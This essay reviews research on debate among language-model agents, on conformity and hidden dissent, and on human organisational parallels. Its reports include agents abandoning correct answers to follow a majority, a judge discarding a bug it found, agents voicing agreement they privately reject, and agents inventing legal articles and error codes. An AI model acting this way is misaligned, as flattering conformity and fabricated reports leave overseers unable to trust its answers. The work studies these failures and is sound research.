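In a typical debate, each agent first answers alone. A program then shows every agent the others' answers, usually with their reasoning. Each agent can also see its own earlier answer when it answers again. After one or more rounds, the most common answer becomes the team's.

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, write the revision step roughly as

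*g*ᵢ(*t*) ~ *l*ᵢ(*q*, *o*ᵢ(*t*), *g*ᵢ(*t*−1)).

Here *g*ᵢ(*t*) is the response of agent *i* in round *t*, *l*ᵢ is that agent's language model, *q* is the question and *o*ᵢ(*t*) is what the other agents wrote in the previous round. The sign ~ means that the response is drawn at random from those the model could write.

Du and colleagues used this procedure in 2023 and reported that it improved accuracy on arithmetic and reasoning problems. Their result made debate popular, but it did not show which part of the procedure helped. A debating team could be more accurate than a single agent because it votes on several answers, because each agent gets a second attempt, or because each agent reads what the others wrote. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) cites a 2025 NeurIPS paper that separated the effect of the vote from that of the exchange between agents and found that most of the gain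 came from the vote.

### Debate compared with simpler methods

Wynn and colleagues compared each team's vote before and after debate, so any change must come from agents revising their answers. They formed ten teams of three agents from GPT-4o-mini and two weaker models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each team answered 100 questions from each of three tests, which covered common sense, general knowledge (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K), and the researchers repeated this five times. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for six of the teams.

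| Team | Common sense | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT-4o-mini | −0.8 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| 1 GPT-4o-mini, 2 Llama | −1.8 | +3.0 | +4.4 |
| 1 of each model | −1.2 | +5.6 | +3.4 |
| 2 GPT-4o-mini, 1 Mistral | −2.2 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | −8.0 | −8.2 | −6.8 |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | −6.6 | −12.0 | +3.8 |

All ten teams did worse on common sense after debating, and seven did worse on MMLU, while six improved on mathematics. Many of the changes are within sampling error, but the biggest losses are well beyond it. Agents moved from right to wrong answers more often than from wrong to right. The instruction in the prompt to use the others' reasoning "as additional advice" may have contributed to this.

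This comparison can't show whether a second attempt without any peers would have done better. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested that with teams of ten copies of one small model, either Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or Ministral-3-8B. The teams worked on hard mathematics and science questions for three rounds. In one condition, the agents debated. In a second, called isolated self-correction, each agent got the same request to revise but saw only its own earlier answer. In a third, agents saw reasoning about unrelated problems, to check whether extra text alone would disturb them.

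Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as self-correction, and its accuracy was equal or lower. Conformity was already high when each agent read only two others. In the worst configuration, the share of problems that at least one agent had solved was 32.3 percentage points higher than the share answered correctly by vote. Some of those solutions were probably luck, since ten attempts at a multiple-choice question will often include the right letter.

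The evidence is strongest for Qwen2.5-7B, which attempted 1,017 mathematics problems. The other two models had samples of 100, with a margin of error of almost ten points, so "equal accuracy" does not rule out a modest difference in either direction. The researchers also deliberately left out roles and supervisors, which most real teams have.

A larger model gave much the same result. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), Hao, Wu and colleagues had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A vote on the first answers was right 76.22% of the time. Accuracy was 77.35% after self-reflection without peers and the same after debate with full reasoning, which used 57% more tokens.

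Individual agents gained from reading their peers. On the questions that had split the team, their accuracy was 42.2% after self-reflection and 45.9% after debate. But the majority vote was no more accurate overall, because debate, compared with self-reflection, made it right on 107 questions and wrong on 107 others. A team that reports how many of its members improved can therefore make its decisions look better than they are.

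### Why agents change their answers

Hao and colleagues show that when an agent changes its answer after debate, it often isn't responding to the other agents. They took the 1,040 questions on which the five agents had disagreed and ran the second round three times from the same first answers. Each agent reconsidered once alone, once after seeing only its peers' answers, and once after seeing their reasoning too. They then sorted the 5,200 agent-question pairs by the least information that led the agent to change its answer.

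| What it took to change the answer | Pairs | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A request to reconsider, with no peers | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Peers' answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Peers' answers and reasoning | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Another 1,687 pairs never changed, and 143 fitted none of the categories. Overall, 37% of the answers changed without peer influence. Of the 3,277 answers that did not change during self-reflection, 960 (29.3%) switched to a peer's answer when the agent saw only the peers' answers, which Hao and colleagues call strict conformity. The third row is the closest to persuasion, because these agents changed their answers only after reading an argument. It is also the only row in which more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

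The 37% rate depends on the model and the wording of the prompt. In the same test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers without peers, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. On a different set of questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider.

A second experiment, in *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026), found a similar pattern when seven models from seven companies judged whether computer programs were correct. On a set of 280 programs, the models were unanimous on 43% at first. A second look without peers raised this to 84%, and a full round of debate raised it to about 94%. Showing the models each other's verdicts without the reasoning produced most of the increase from 84% to 94%.

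The other judges' verdicts mainly affected which way a judge changed its own. In a full debate, 96.3% of changed verdicts moved towards the majority that the judge had seen. When Shu replaced the real verdicts with random ones and stock justifications, 89.5% of changes still followed the displayed majority. One judge correctly found a bug but then gave up its verdict, writing "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation". The share of verdicts that judges changed ranged from 0.7% for GLM-5-Turbo to 26.1% for Doubao-Seed-1.6.

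Cau and Pansanella's study of opinion dynamics, *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (*EPJ Data Science*, 2025), seems to contradict this. They simulated debates among large groups of agents and concluded that the agents converge through "a structured and asymmetric persuasion process" and not through blind conformity. Their main reason is that agents were more likely to move towards an opinion that agreed with the statement under discussion.

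*Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (Cau, Pansanella and colleagues, 2025), a preprint that appears to report the same experiment, describes the set-up more fully. There were 140 agents, all running either Mistral-7B or Llama-3-8B, with opinions on a seven-point scale. They discussed the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. At each step, one agent argued for its opinion and a second agent accepted, rejected or ignored the argument, changing its own opinion by one point at most.

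When opinions started out evenly spread or polarised, the agents ended up agreeing with the statement, whether it was that the ship is the same or that the ship is different. Good arguments should not settle the puzzle both ways, so the wording of the statement must account for much of the agreement. The one clear exception was a population of Llama agents that started with a large majority in strong disagreement and went on disagreeing. The preprint names sycophancy as one of the agents' main characteristics, but the journal article rejects that explanation.

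The two readings conflict less than their titles suggest, because they classify changes differently. Hao and colleagues separate changes that follow a peer's bare answer from changes that occur only when the agent also sees the peer's reasoning. Cau and Pansanella call the process persuasion because acceptance depends on which opinion is offered, and they also found that logical fallacies had a measurable effect. An agent that agrees with whatever statement it gets would count as selective in their sense, even if arguments never influenced it. The preprint describes no condition in which agents reconsidered alone or saw an opinion without an argument, so the design as described can't separate the causes that Hao and colleagues separate. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) describes the evidence in this field as largely qualitative.

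The controlled experiments deserve more weight on why agents yield. But "blind conformity" doesn't quite describe their findings either, because an agent that sees four peers choose another answer has some evidence that it is wrong, though less if they all run on the same model. In Hao and colleagues' main test, agents that were initially wrong and had at least one correct peer switched to the right answer more often than agents that were initially right switched to a wrong one. The difference was 8.75 points after adjusting for how many peers supported the agent's first answer.

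Agents can be persuaded by false arguments as well as sound ones. Hao and colleagues picked 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead and had one peer assert a wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted it 64.4% of the time when the peer gave only the answer, and 87.0% when the peer added a plausible false explanation. On the same material, the rates for DeepSeek-V4-Flash were 20.0% and 37.2%. A prompt encouraging independence, given to the agents most likely to change their answers, did not improve accuracy, because it suppressed good changes along with bad ones.

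### What lies behind a changed answer

When an agent gives in, its new answer may no longer match what the model would compute from the question. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked for this mismatch inside four open models. They used questions with an unstated middle step, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located?" The agent answers Madrid, and then three scripted peers all say Rome. Nobody has written "Spain" by the time the agent answers again, so any trace of Spain in the model's internal activity comes from the model itself.

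To find such traces, Ni and Zou used the Jacobian lens, which estimates from a model's intermediate layers what words it is close to producing. They measured how often the original premise (here, Spain) was among the lens's top 100 candidates, then subtracted the same figure for an unrelated premise. The table gives this difference for agents that gave in. The agents could see their own first answers in the main runs but not in a follow-up.

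| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Gave in, first answer hidden | Trace of premise, visible | Trace of premise, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

All four models retained some trace of the premise after giving in, although Llama's was negligible when it could see its first answer. The trace survived when the first answer was hidden, so the models can't simply have been copying it from that answer. They probably worked out the country again from the question while stating the majority's capital.

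As Ni and Zou say, this does not show that the agent still believed its first answer. Amplifying the trace sometimes brought back the original answer in the two Qwen models, up to 41% of the time in the smaller one, but had no such effect in Gemma or Llama. A weak trace doesn't prove that an agent was persuaded, either. When a coordinator ordered agents to report a given answer, the trace almost disappeared in three of the four models, though nobody had tried to persuade the agents.

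The experiment covers only facts the model reliably got right (3% to 9% of the collection) and peers that repeated one sentence word for word. In free debates among three copies of each model, a vote based on the internal traces was no more accurate than the ordinary vote in the first round. The results suggest that counting agreeing agents can overstate their agreement, but the method doesn't yet offer a better way to decide.

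The most practical result may be that hiding the first answer, a single line, changed Qwen3.5-4B from the most stubborn of the four models to the most compliant. Whether a reviewing agent holds to its objection may depend on whether the harness keeps that objection in its context.

Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues, whose study was mentioned earlier, looked for hidden disagreement in what agents write by comparing their public and off-the-record positions. They ran 750 conversations with ten models. Under social pressure, the average gap was 40%, but it varied widely by model. Gemini 3.1 Pro's two positions differed in about nine out of ten cases, GPT-5.4's in roughly six, and Claude Opus 4.6's in fewer than one. The agents' conversation partners, whom the pressure did not target, showed almost no gap. Added background that supported the position fitting the agent's role didn't create a gap either,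 so a longer prompt alone doesn't explain the effect.

In one promotion case, an agent said off the record that it had sided with the committee "to maintain momentum and honor my sponsor's influence", although it found the evidence insufficient. The prompt had supplied the sponsor, and a model that plays a junior colleague well can also produce what such a person would say in private. The rates therefore can't be applied to a compliance team whose prompts don't mention careers. They are still a reason to be careful with prompts that give an agent something to lose by objecting, such as one telling a compliance agent that the manager values colleagues who don't delay launches.

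Both studies are about false agreement. They bear on approvals that are performative, and say little about whether an objection is.

### What a team loses when it agrees

Shu's experiment bears more directly on disagreement, because it measured how informative the split votes were before the debate removed them. Running the programs on a full set of tests showed which were correct. Across all 600 programs, the first majority was right 65.3% of the time when the judges had split four to three and 85.5% of the time otherwise, so the objections were informative even though no judge had been assigned to be a critic.

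Shu then followed the 291 programs for which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round. Unanimity rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round of debate, while accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. The majority was wrong on 24 programs before the debate, and at least one judge had dissented on 16 of these. After three rounds, the majority was wrong on 22 programs, and the judges were unanimous on all of them. A manager that investigated only split votes could have caught up to two-thirds of the errors before the debate, but none after three rounds.

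The 291 programs were easier than average because judges' answers tended to be unreadable on the most disputed programs. A smaller run on mathematics problems showed the same pattern, with unanimous errors rising from one to seven.

An outside check can lose its effect for the same reason. Shu ran each program on a fifth of its tests and let the result replace one judge's vote. Before the debate, this changed the decision in 8 of 2,037 trials, each time for the better. After one round of debate, it never changed the decision. One vote can only matter when the rest are almost evenly divided. For a compliance team, this applies only to checks that count as one vote among many. A lookup showing that Article 57 doesn't exist should settle the matter whatever the vote.

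Letting a manager overrule the majority is risky too. Shu cites an experiment by He and colleagues in which a model read the whole debate and could reverse the decision. Only 42.7% of its reversals were correct, and overall accuracy fell.

Teams may also lose the facts behind a disagreement. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, agents held different facts about a moral dilemma or a news topic and argued for three rounds. By the last round, the messages of GPT-4.1 teams contained 27% to 47% of the facts that mattered to the question, while those of Gemini 3 or Qwen 3.5 teams contained 62% to 78%. The count includes only facts that an agent repeated in its latest message, so some of the loss may be due to brevity. A manager that reads only the final messages will still miss those facts.

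### Objections assigned in advance

Some developers write disagreement into the prompt. *RedDebate* (2025), a system meant to make models' answers safer, includes a "devil" agent that must dispute other agents' answers "regardless of their correctness". In *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026), an advocate presents only the strengths of a student's essay and a skeptic only its weaknesses. When an objection is forced, a manager could learn something only from its content.

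Giving agents opposed roles can mislead whoever has to decide between them. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025), one agent explained a true answer in neutral terms, another forcefully defended a false one, and a third model judged. According to Wynn and colleagues, the judge often chose the false answer with high confidence. The experiment deliberately disadvantaged the truthful agent by instructing it not to use persuasive techniques. A compliance agent that reports a plain fact to a manager may face a similar disadvantage against a colleague whose role is to promote the launch.

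An assigned role also doesn't guarantee that disagreement lasts. The agents in *The Deliberative Illusion* started with assigned stances, but their final positions stayed close to those the underlying model already tended towards. Reza, in *The Social Laboratory*, gave agents different personas and incentives and found that they consistently reached high semantic agreement, with an average score above 0.88. A high score doesn't necessarily mean that the agents took the same side, because opposing texts on the same topic can be semantically similar.

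The most direct comparison of teams with and without a permanent contrarian comes from Counsel, a company that sells a debate system. *What if your devil's advocate is making things worse?* describes the company's own test on 200 invented business decisions. In its table, raters gave the recommendations 6.8 out of 10 for robustness with the contrarian and 6.2 without, which contradicts Counsel's claim that a permanent contrarian made deliberation worse. The company's product, which brings in a critic only when agents start to agree without new evidence, scored highest.

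By Counsel's count, the other agents wrote 142 words in reply to the contrarian in the first round and 52 in the third, while their replies to other roles hardly shrank. This deserves a proper test. If it holds up, a critic that always objects would lose its effect on the decision within a few rounds and then fail the consequence test as well as the sensitivity test.

Counsel's *Same model, same blind spots* reports a second test, in which an advocate and a skeptic shared 71% to 74% of their words when they ran on the same model, and 31% to 38% when they ran on models from different companies. Counsel calls the first case "theatrical disagreement". But two sound arguments from one model can share many words simply because the model favors certain vocabulary. The company acknowledges that its measure doesn't show whether two arguments share their reasoning.

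None of these experiments applied both the sensitivity test and the consequence test to an assigned critic. Doing so requires correct answers to score against, which Counsel lacked, although it did assign positions. The debate studies had correct answers, but their agents chose their own positions.

### When debate helps

The strongest evidence for debate comes from cases in which some agent has the right answer or a fact that the others lack. Hao and colleagues set the answers of four peers by hand and measured how often an agent ended up with the right answer. It did so 5.6% of the time with no correct peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. Right answers therefore spread, but mostly once about half of the team holds them. In the ordinary debates, of the agents that were wrong and stayed wrong when they reconsidered alone, 49% had no correct peer.

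This helps explain Wynn and colleagues' mixed results. The team with one agent of each model gained 5.6 points on MMLU, plausibly because GPT-4o-mini was often right and the others could follow it. When two weak agents outnumbered a somewhat better one, the same tendency to follow others led to the 12-point loss.

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that agents debating logic puzzles rarely overturned a wrong consensus, but that these reversals contributed more to final accuracy than any other kind of change. Weaker models were poor at judging arguments, so they were less able to recognise when a dissenter was right.

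Debate has a clearer advantage when agents hold different information. *Elenchus* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues in which debate made judges more accurate because the debaters had information that the judges lacked. The Mythos 5 groups in Anthropic's experiment with divided facts probably benefited in the same way, because a vote without discussion would have tended to favour the wrong option.

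If four agents reviewing a product launch all recall Saudi law from memory, discussion will mostly make them agree more. If one of them has opened the statute, the others can learn from it through discussion, though a single correct agent usually lost to three wrong ones in Hao and colleagues' test. The correct agent may have a better chance if it sends the list of articles along with its conclusion, because the others can then count the 43 articles themselves.

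## Whether human organisations show the same failures

People also approve plans without opening the statute they are based on. Someone could still argue that the failures of agent teams have no analogue in organisational theory, the study of how people in companies and public bodies divide work and make decisions. If that were right, decades of research on bad advice, careless citation and token dissent would be of little use to anyone designing a team of agents.

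### The argument that there is no analogue

Organisational theorists usually assume that an employee who makes a false statement either gains from it or has misunderstood something. They also assume that employees hold beliefs and face sanctions, such as losing their jobs, if they are caught making things up. Because they expect dissent to harm the dissenter, they worry that people will object too rarely.

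None of this clearly applies to an AI agent. The compliance agent in the fitness app example gained nothing by citing Article 57, and the critic lost nothing by objecting. The compliance agent also has no pay to lose, and it may have had no belief about Saudi law that could be mistaken.

Hardly anyone seems to defend the whole argument, but parts of it are common. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, call a team of language-model agents "still fundamentally different from a human organization", partly because the agents lack bodies and a human upbringing. Reid and colleagues describe AI as "more alien" than people and warn that intuitions about human ability can mislead when applied to agents. Schneier on Security's *AI & Humans* (2026) says AIs can behave in "truly bizarre" ways when they make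 things up, though their successes often look familiar. Xian's and Reid's groups still recommend borrowing from research on human organisations.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if every premise is true of agents. Two failures can look alike and damage a decision in the same way but have different causes, and some remedies, such as looking up a citation, work whatever the cause. People also sometimes fail in these ways with no stake in the outcome and no false belief, as the history of one invented reference shows.

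### Invented rules

Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates safety at work, set up a Myth Busters Challenge Panel in April 2012 to take complaints about advice and decisions that employers, insurers, consultants and others had justified by "health and safety". According to *Dangerous daffodils and 10 more elf and safety myths*, a government press notice, the panel considered over 350 cases in its first few years.

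*Health and Safety Myth-Busters Challenge Panel* (Dunlop, 2014) analysed the 272 cases from the first two years and recorded the apparent cause or causes of each.

| Evidence of | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A "better safe than sorry" attitude | 161 | 59% |
| Poor staff training | 107 | 39% |
| A person who could be blamed for deciding otherwise | 101 | 37% |
| A wrong assumption that a regulation existed | 86 | 32% |
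| Fear of legal action | 76 | 28% |
| Avoiding costs | 68 | 25% |

The 86 cases in the fourth row are the human counterpart of fabricated regulations. In one, somebody worried that standing on an office chair to hang bunting for the Queen's Jubilee would break safety regulations. In other cases, people cited a rule mainly because it was convenient. The HSE classed 123 cases, or 45%, as excuses or poor customer service, including one in which a hairdresser refused a customer a drink on health and safety grounds.

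Even with people, it is hard to tell whether a false claim about a rule comes from self-interest or error. The HSE classed 27 of the 86 cases with a mistaken assumption as excuses or poor service. Someone who wants to refuse a request and half remembers a rule against it may not know whether the wish or the memory came first.

The panel's cases are not a random sample, so they can't show how often people invent rules. They are also mostly prohibitions, because people complain when someone stops them from doing something. But they support the earlier point that an invented prohibition can last until somebody asks the authority that would have made it. Members of the public reported 63% of the cases, and most teams of agents have no equivalent group to report invented rules.

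Organisations even attributed some of the rules to a real statute. SHP's *HSE challenge panel kept busy fighting the good fight* (2012) lists an outdoors shop in Sheffield that cited the Health and Safety at Work Act to its customers.

Experts can also mislead people about the law, and their mistakes may spread further. In *Professional Construction of Law* (1992), Edelman, Abraham and Erlanger studied a doctrine, then new in the United States, that allowed employees in limited circumstances to sue an employer for firing them without good cause. The researchers used published court cases from six states to estimate the risk to employers, and found that journals for personnel managers and lawyers described a far greater threat than the cases supported.

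The doctrine was real, so the journals exaggerated a rule rather than inventing one. An agent similarly exaggerates when it attaches a stricter duty to a real legal article. Self-interest may partly explain the journals' exaggeration, because an employer that fears lawsuits needs more advice from both professions. But a personnel manager who read the warning and passed it on could have been sincere. The exaggeration then continues without the motive that may have started it, much as the thirty-day notice passed from the compliance agent's message into the launch schedule.

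Agents sometimes invent things in situations where a person would have a motive to do so. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026), by JPMorgan's AI research group, describes customer-facing agents given rules that no honest answer could satisfy all at once. For example, the system behind an agent might fail when the agent has to stay in character, withhold certain data and never send the customer elsewhere. The agents made up explanations, such as error codes, and kept doing so once they had started. An employee with the same orders might well blame health and safety. HSE's *'It's because of health and safety'* describes people using the phrase as a "convenient excuse" or to disguise unpopular decisions. An agent's instructions can leave it with only false answers even if it has no wish to avoid embarrassment.

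### Invented references

One of the most cited invented references in science, "The art of writing a scientific article", credited to Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton, is older than ChatGPT. The publisher Elsevier made it up to show authors how to format a reference. Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017), in *The mystery of the phantom reference*, found 398 citations to it in the Web of Science, a large citation database.

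Nearly 90% of the citing works were conference papers, and nearly two-thirds of those appeared in Procedia, an Elsevier series. Authors for such conferences received a template of sample text to replace, with the invented reference at the end, and some apparently forgot to delete it. About 235 of the series' nearly 85,000 papers contain the reference, or roughly one in 360. Topaz and colleagues found fabricated references in one in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in early 2026.

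Harzing looked at the 20 most cited papers that cited the phantom reference and could open 12. Eight of those cited it in their text to support a statement on an unrelated subject, such as semiconductors or blood pressure. Harzing suspects this came from a bug in typesetting or proofing software, combined with numbered references, which make such errors hard to spot.

This case doesn't fit well with the premise that people make false statements out of self-interest or mistaken belief. These authors had nothing to gain from citing a paper on scientific writing, and most of them probably never formed a belief about it. They filled in a form and left one part unchanged. A model does something similar when it completes a reference to match the usual format.

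The resemblance is limited, though, because hundreds of papers cited the same phantom reference, whereas models mostly invent a new one each time. Once Harzing and Kroonenberg had exposed the phantom, any editor could search for its title, but a list of known phantoms would catch few of the references that models invent. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, argues that such references existed before language models and gives another example, a nonexistent paper with 43 citations in Google Scholar.

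False details also spread when authors copy references from one another. Simkin and Roychowdhury's *Read before you cite!* examined 4,300 citations of a famous physics paper. Of these, 196 contained misprints, but only 45 of the misprints were different, and one appeared 78 times. Two people rarely mistype a page number the same way by chance, so nearly all the repeats must be copies.

In their model, each new author finds the reference in an earlier paper and either consults the original, with probability *R*, or copies the reference as it stands. Let *N* be the number of citations, *T* the number with a misprint and *D* the number of distinct misprints. Then

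*R* = (*D*/*T*) · (*N* − *T*)/(*N* − *D*),

which comes to about 0.22. Simkin and Roychowdhury conclude that only about 20% of the people who cite a paper have read it.

Copying a reference is weak evidence that an author did not read the paper. Princeton CITP's *Sloppy Science* objects that an author may read a paper and still copy the reference from somewhere else. ORI (2003), a newsletter of the US Office of Research Integrity, mentions another physicist's estimate that 50% read the original. But Simkin and Roychowdhury define a reader broadly, as anyone who at least consulted a trusted source when compiling the reference list. The misprints are better evidence of whether authors checked a trusted source than of whether they read the paper, and such a check is enough to expose an invented source.

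Even 20% is better than what Shekkizhar and colleagues found in their runs, where agents never went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. If one author in five looks up a source before citing it, the chance that ten in a row don't is only about 11%.

Looking up a source often protects only the person who does it, however, because an author who can't find a paper will usually leave it out, and the papers that already cite it stay uncorrected. The Van der Geer phantom had nearly 400 citations before Kroonenberg, a retired professor of statistics, tried to find it, failed and told a colleague. Claims can also survive after people lose track of their sources. Harzing (2025), in *How click-bait was transformed into “fact” through poor academic referencing practices*, largely blames careless referencing for the common belief that most academic articles never get cited.

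### Staged dissent

Organisational research is most useful on staged dissent, because people have long assigned someone the role of critic. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), Irving Janis studied foreign policy disasters such as the Bay of Pigs invasion, and found that advisers had kept their doubts to themselves and taken one another's silence for agreement. He recommended appointing a devil's advocate at important meetings, but warned that the role could become token.

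Something similar happened to George Ball, who argued inside Lyndon Johnson's administration against escalating the Vietnam War. His colleagues came to treat him as the in-house devil's advocate, listened to his objections and escalated anyway. Ball was sincere, but if the label meant his objections could no longer change anything, they failed the consequence test, just as the fitness app critic's complaint did.

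*Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), by Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers, compared groups in which one member really held a minority view with groups in which a member only played devil's advocate, in one of three versions of the role. Groups with a real dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups with any version of the devil's advocate.

This is good evidence that a staged objection is a poor substitute for a real one among people, but it doesn't carry over directly to teams of agents. The experiment measured how well a group thinks after hearing dissent, not whether the dissenter objects more often to bad plans than to good ones, which is the information a manager agent needs. It is also unclear what would count as an authentic dissenter in a team whose members all have role prompts. The nearest equivalent is probably an agent that objects because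 of something in its documents, not because it was told to.

John Meyer and Brian Rowan offer an explanation in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) for why an organisation would keep a critic that changes nothing. They argue that organisations adopt departments, job titles and procedures partly because outsiders expect them and because they make an organisation look legitimate. Where these structures would get in the way of the work, the organisation keeps them for show and does the work separately, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling.

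A company that shows an auditor its critic agent's log as proof of scrutiny would fit this account well. The company benefits from the ceremony, so it does not matter whether the critic has beliefs or anything to gain. The theory needs hardly any adaptation here, because it is still being applied to people.

Dissent is risky in most workplaces, and the risk deters trivial objections along with some serious ones. A manager therefore has reason to listen when someone risks a promotion to object, but should not read much into silence. An AI agent's objection lacks this signal but can still be informative. Claude Haiku 5.5 risked nothing when it reviewed chip designs, yet its objections were strong evidence of a bug.

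### Whether agent teams fail for the same reasons

Jeremy McEntire, head of engineering at the company Wander, makes the boldest claim of similarity in *The Organizational Physics of Multi-Agent AI* (2026). McEntire told Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology News, in an interview for its article *Agentic AI Swarms Degrade Decision-Making*, that AI systems "fail for the same structural reasons as human organizations", even when every specifically human cause is removed.

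McEntire gave 28 programming tasks to agents organised in four ways. A single agent completed all of them. A hierarchy, with workers reporting to one lead, completed 64%, and agents that coordinated only through a shared environment completed 32%. A pipeline, in which agents worked one after another, made plans but completed none of the tasks.

Pulse 2.0's *Interview With Jeremy McEntire About The Organizational Physics Of Multi-Agent AI* gives the reasoning behind the test, which is that if agents arranged like a company fail as companies do, even with no people involved, the cause must be "the physics of coordination" and not human psychology. The result supports only the weaker conclusion that coordination can break down without human motives. Those motives may still cause much of the trouble in real companies, and no human teams attempted the 28 tasks for comparison. McEntire also says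 that AI pipelines show the same dysfunction because developers trained the models on the output of human organisations. If so, the experiment did not remove the human causes, because the models had already learned from them.

The record of the paper's second version reports that coordination overhead rises from 25.5% with three agents to 69.4% with 15, with exactly zero variation between models. A steep rise is plausible, because a team of three has three possible pairs and a team of 15 has 105. But runs of different language models would hardly ever produce identical overheads, so the figures may have been calculated from the team's layout rather than measured. McEntire's ranking of structures may also not hold generally, since *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) reports the opposite on effectiveness.

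Two follow-up studies by McEntire are more directly relevant to staged dissent. Mechanisms added to the pipelines to prevent dysfunction instead produced it, including rejections without a factual basis and "verification theater", in which results look reliable although nobody has properly verified them. This resembles what Meyer and Rowan described in human organisations. The magazine does not report how often these failures occurred.

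*Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, starts from problems that any group with a goal must solve, which it calls "substrate-neutral" because they arise for people and programs alike. The failures in an existing taxonomy of 1,642 runs fit these problems almost perfectly. The taxonomy appears to be MAST, which has no category for making up a source or a rule, so the fit was tested for coordination failures but not for fabrication. *EAIR* (2026), a study of agent teams in companies, also credits organisational theory with anticipating groupthink and "normal accidents" (which arise from how the parts of a complex system interact), but neither is about fabrication.

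Reid and colleagues are more cautious. They think the failures of agent teams often mirror those of human teams but can be more common, because agents' abilities are uneven in ways people don't expect. In their invented example, a forecasting agent that handles difficult market data misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K". The purchasing agent orders material for 105,000 units, and the production and logistics agents plan around that order. A person in the purchasing department would probably have asked why demand had grown tenfold.

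Direct comparisons between people and agents are rare. *Beyond Static Responses* (2025) describes one in which agents running GPT-4 and Llama 2 anonymously joined people to discuss subjects such as climate-friendly diets. The agents changed their views more often than the people did, which supports the claim that they yield more readily. But they were also much less persuasive, with people six times more likely to influence one another, which would make the agents' mistakes less likely to spread. Newer models may be more persuasive.

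### Principals, agents and borrowed principles

Economists use principal-agent theory to study bosses who can't see what their employees are doing. The boss is the principal and the employee is the agent, meaning someone who acts for another. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the theory to teams of AI agents in which a supervisor agent hands out tasks. The theory applies when the subordinate has information the supervisor lacks and also has different goals.

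They illustrate it with a gold mine whose owner can't observe how hard a miner works. A find is worth 2,000 dollars, and otherwise the mine yields 500. The chance of a find is two-thirds if the miner works hard and one-third if not. A fixed wage gives the miner no reason to work hard, so the owner pays as little as possible, which in this simplified case is nothing, and expects 1,000 dollars. If the owner instead pays 100 dollars for a find and nothing otherwise, hard work earns the miner about 33 dollars more on average. That is worthwhile if the effort costs the miner less than that, and the owner's expected profit then rises to about 1,433 dollars.

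The part about hidden information describes the compliance agent well, because the manager could not see that the agent had never opened the law. The part about goals fits much worse, since nothing suggests that the agent was aiming to give a false answer. Rauba and colleagues argue that hidden information is harmless if agents report truthfully and share the supervisor's goals. Their main concern is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues a goal of its own. A hallucinating agent falls between these two cases because it reports falsely without having a conflicting goal.

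This affects which of the economists' remedies can work. Monitoring doesn't depend on motives, so a manager can still check whether the compliance agent called a tool before it cited an article. A bonus for correct citations wouldn't motivate an agent that can't spend it, but developers can build a similar incentive into training, such as the penalties for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues propose.

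Xian and colleagues would decide such questions by experiment. They call an organisational principle *H* constructive for a system *S* if it performs better on average over a set of tasks than a baseline principle *H*₀:

E[*R*(*S*; *H*)] > E[*R*(*S*; *H*₀)],

where *R* measures performance. By this standard, a management idea has to prove itself on agents however well it works for people. Caution seems justified, because assigned roles are about as basic to human organisations as anything, yet they made little or no difference to the agent teams that Pitre and colleagues and Anthropic studied.

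### Differences in kind and in degree

Fabrication now takes far less effort. A person inventing a precedent has to think up the parties, a volume number and some plausible facts, so a detailed citation used to be modest evidence that somebody had seen the source. A model can add such details with no extra effort. The difference is one of degree, but it makes precision nearly worthless as a sign of care. Precise fabrications are at least easier to check. A reader can look up "Article 57", whereas it is hard to check an appeal to "health and safety", which the HSE notes some people use as a catch-all phrase.

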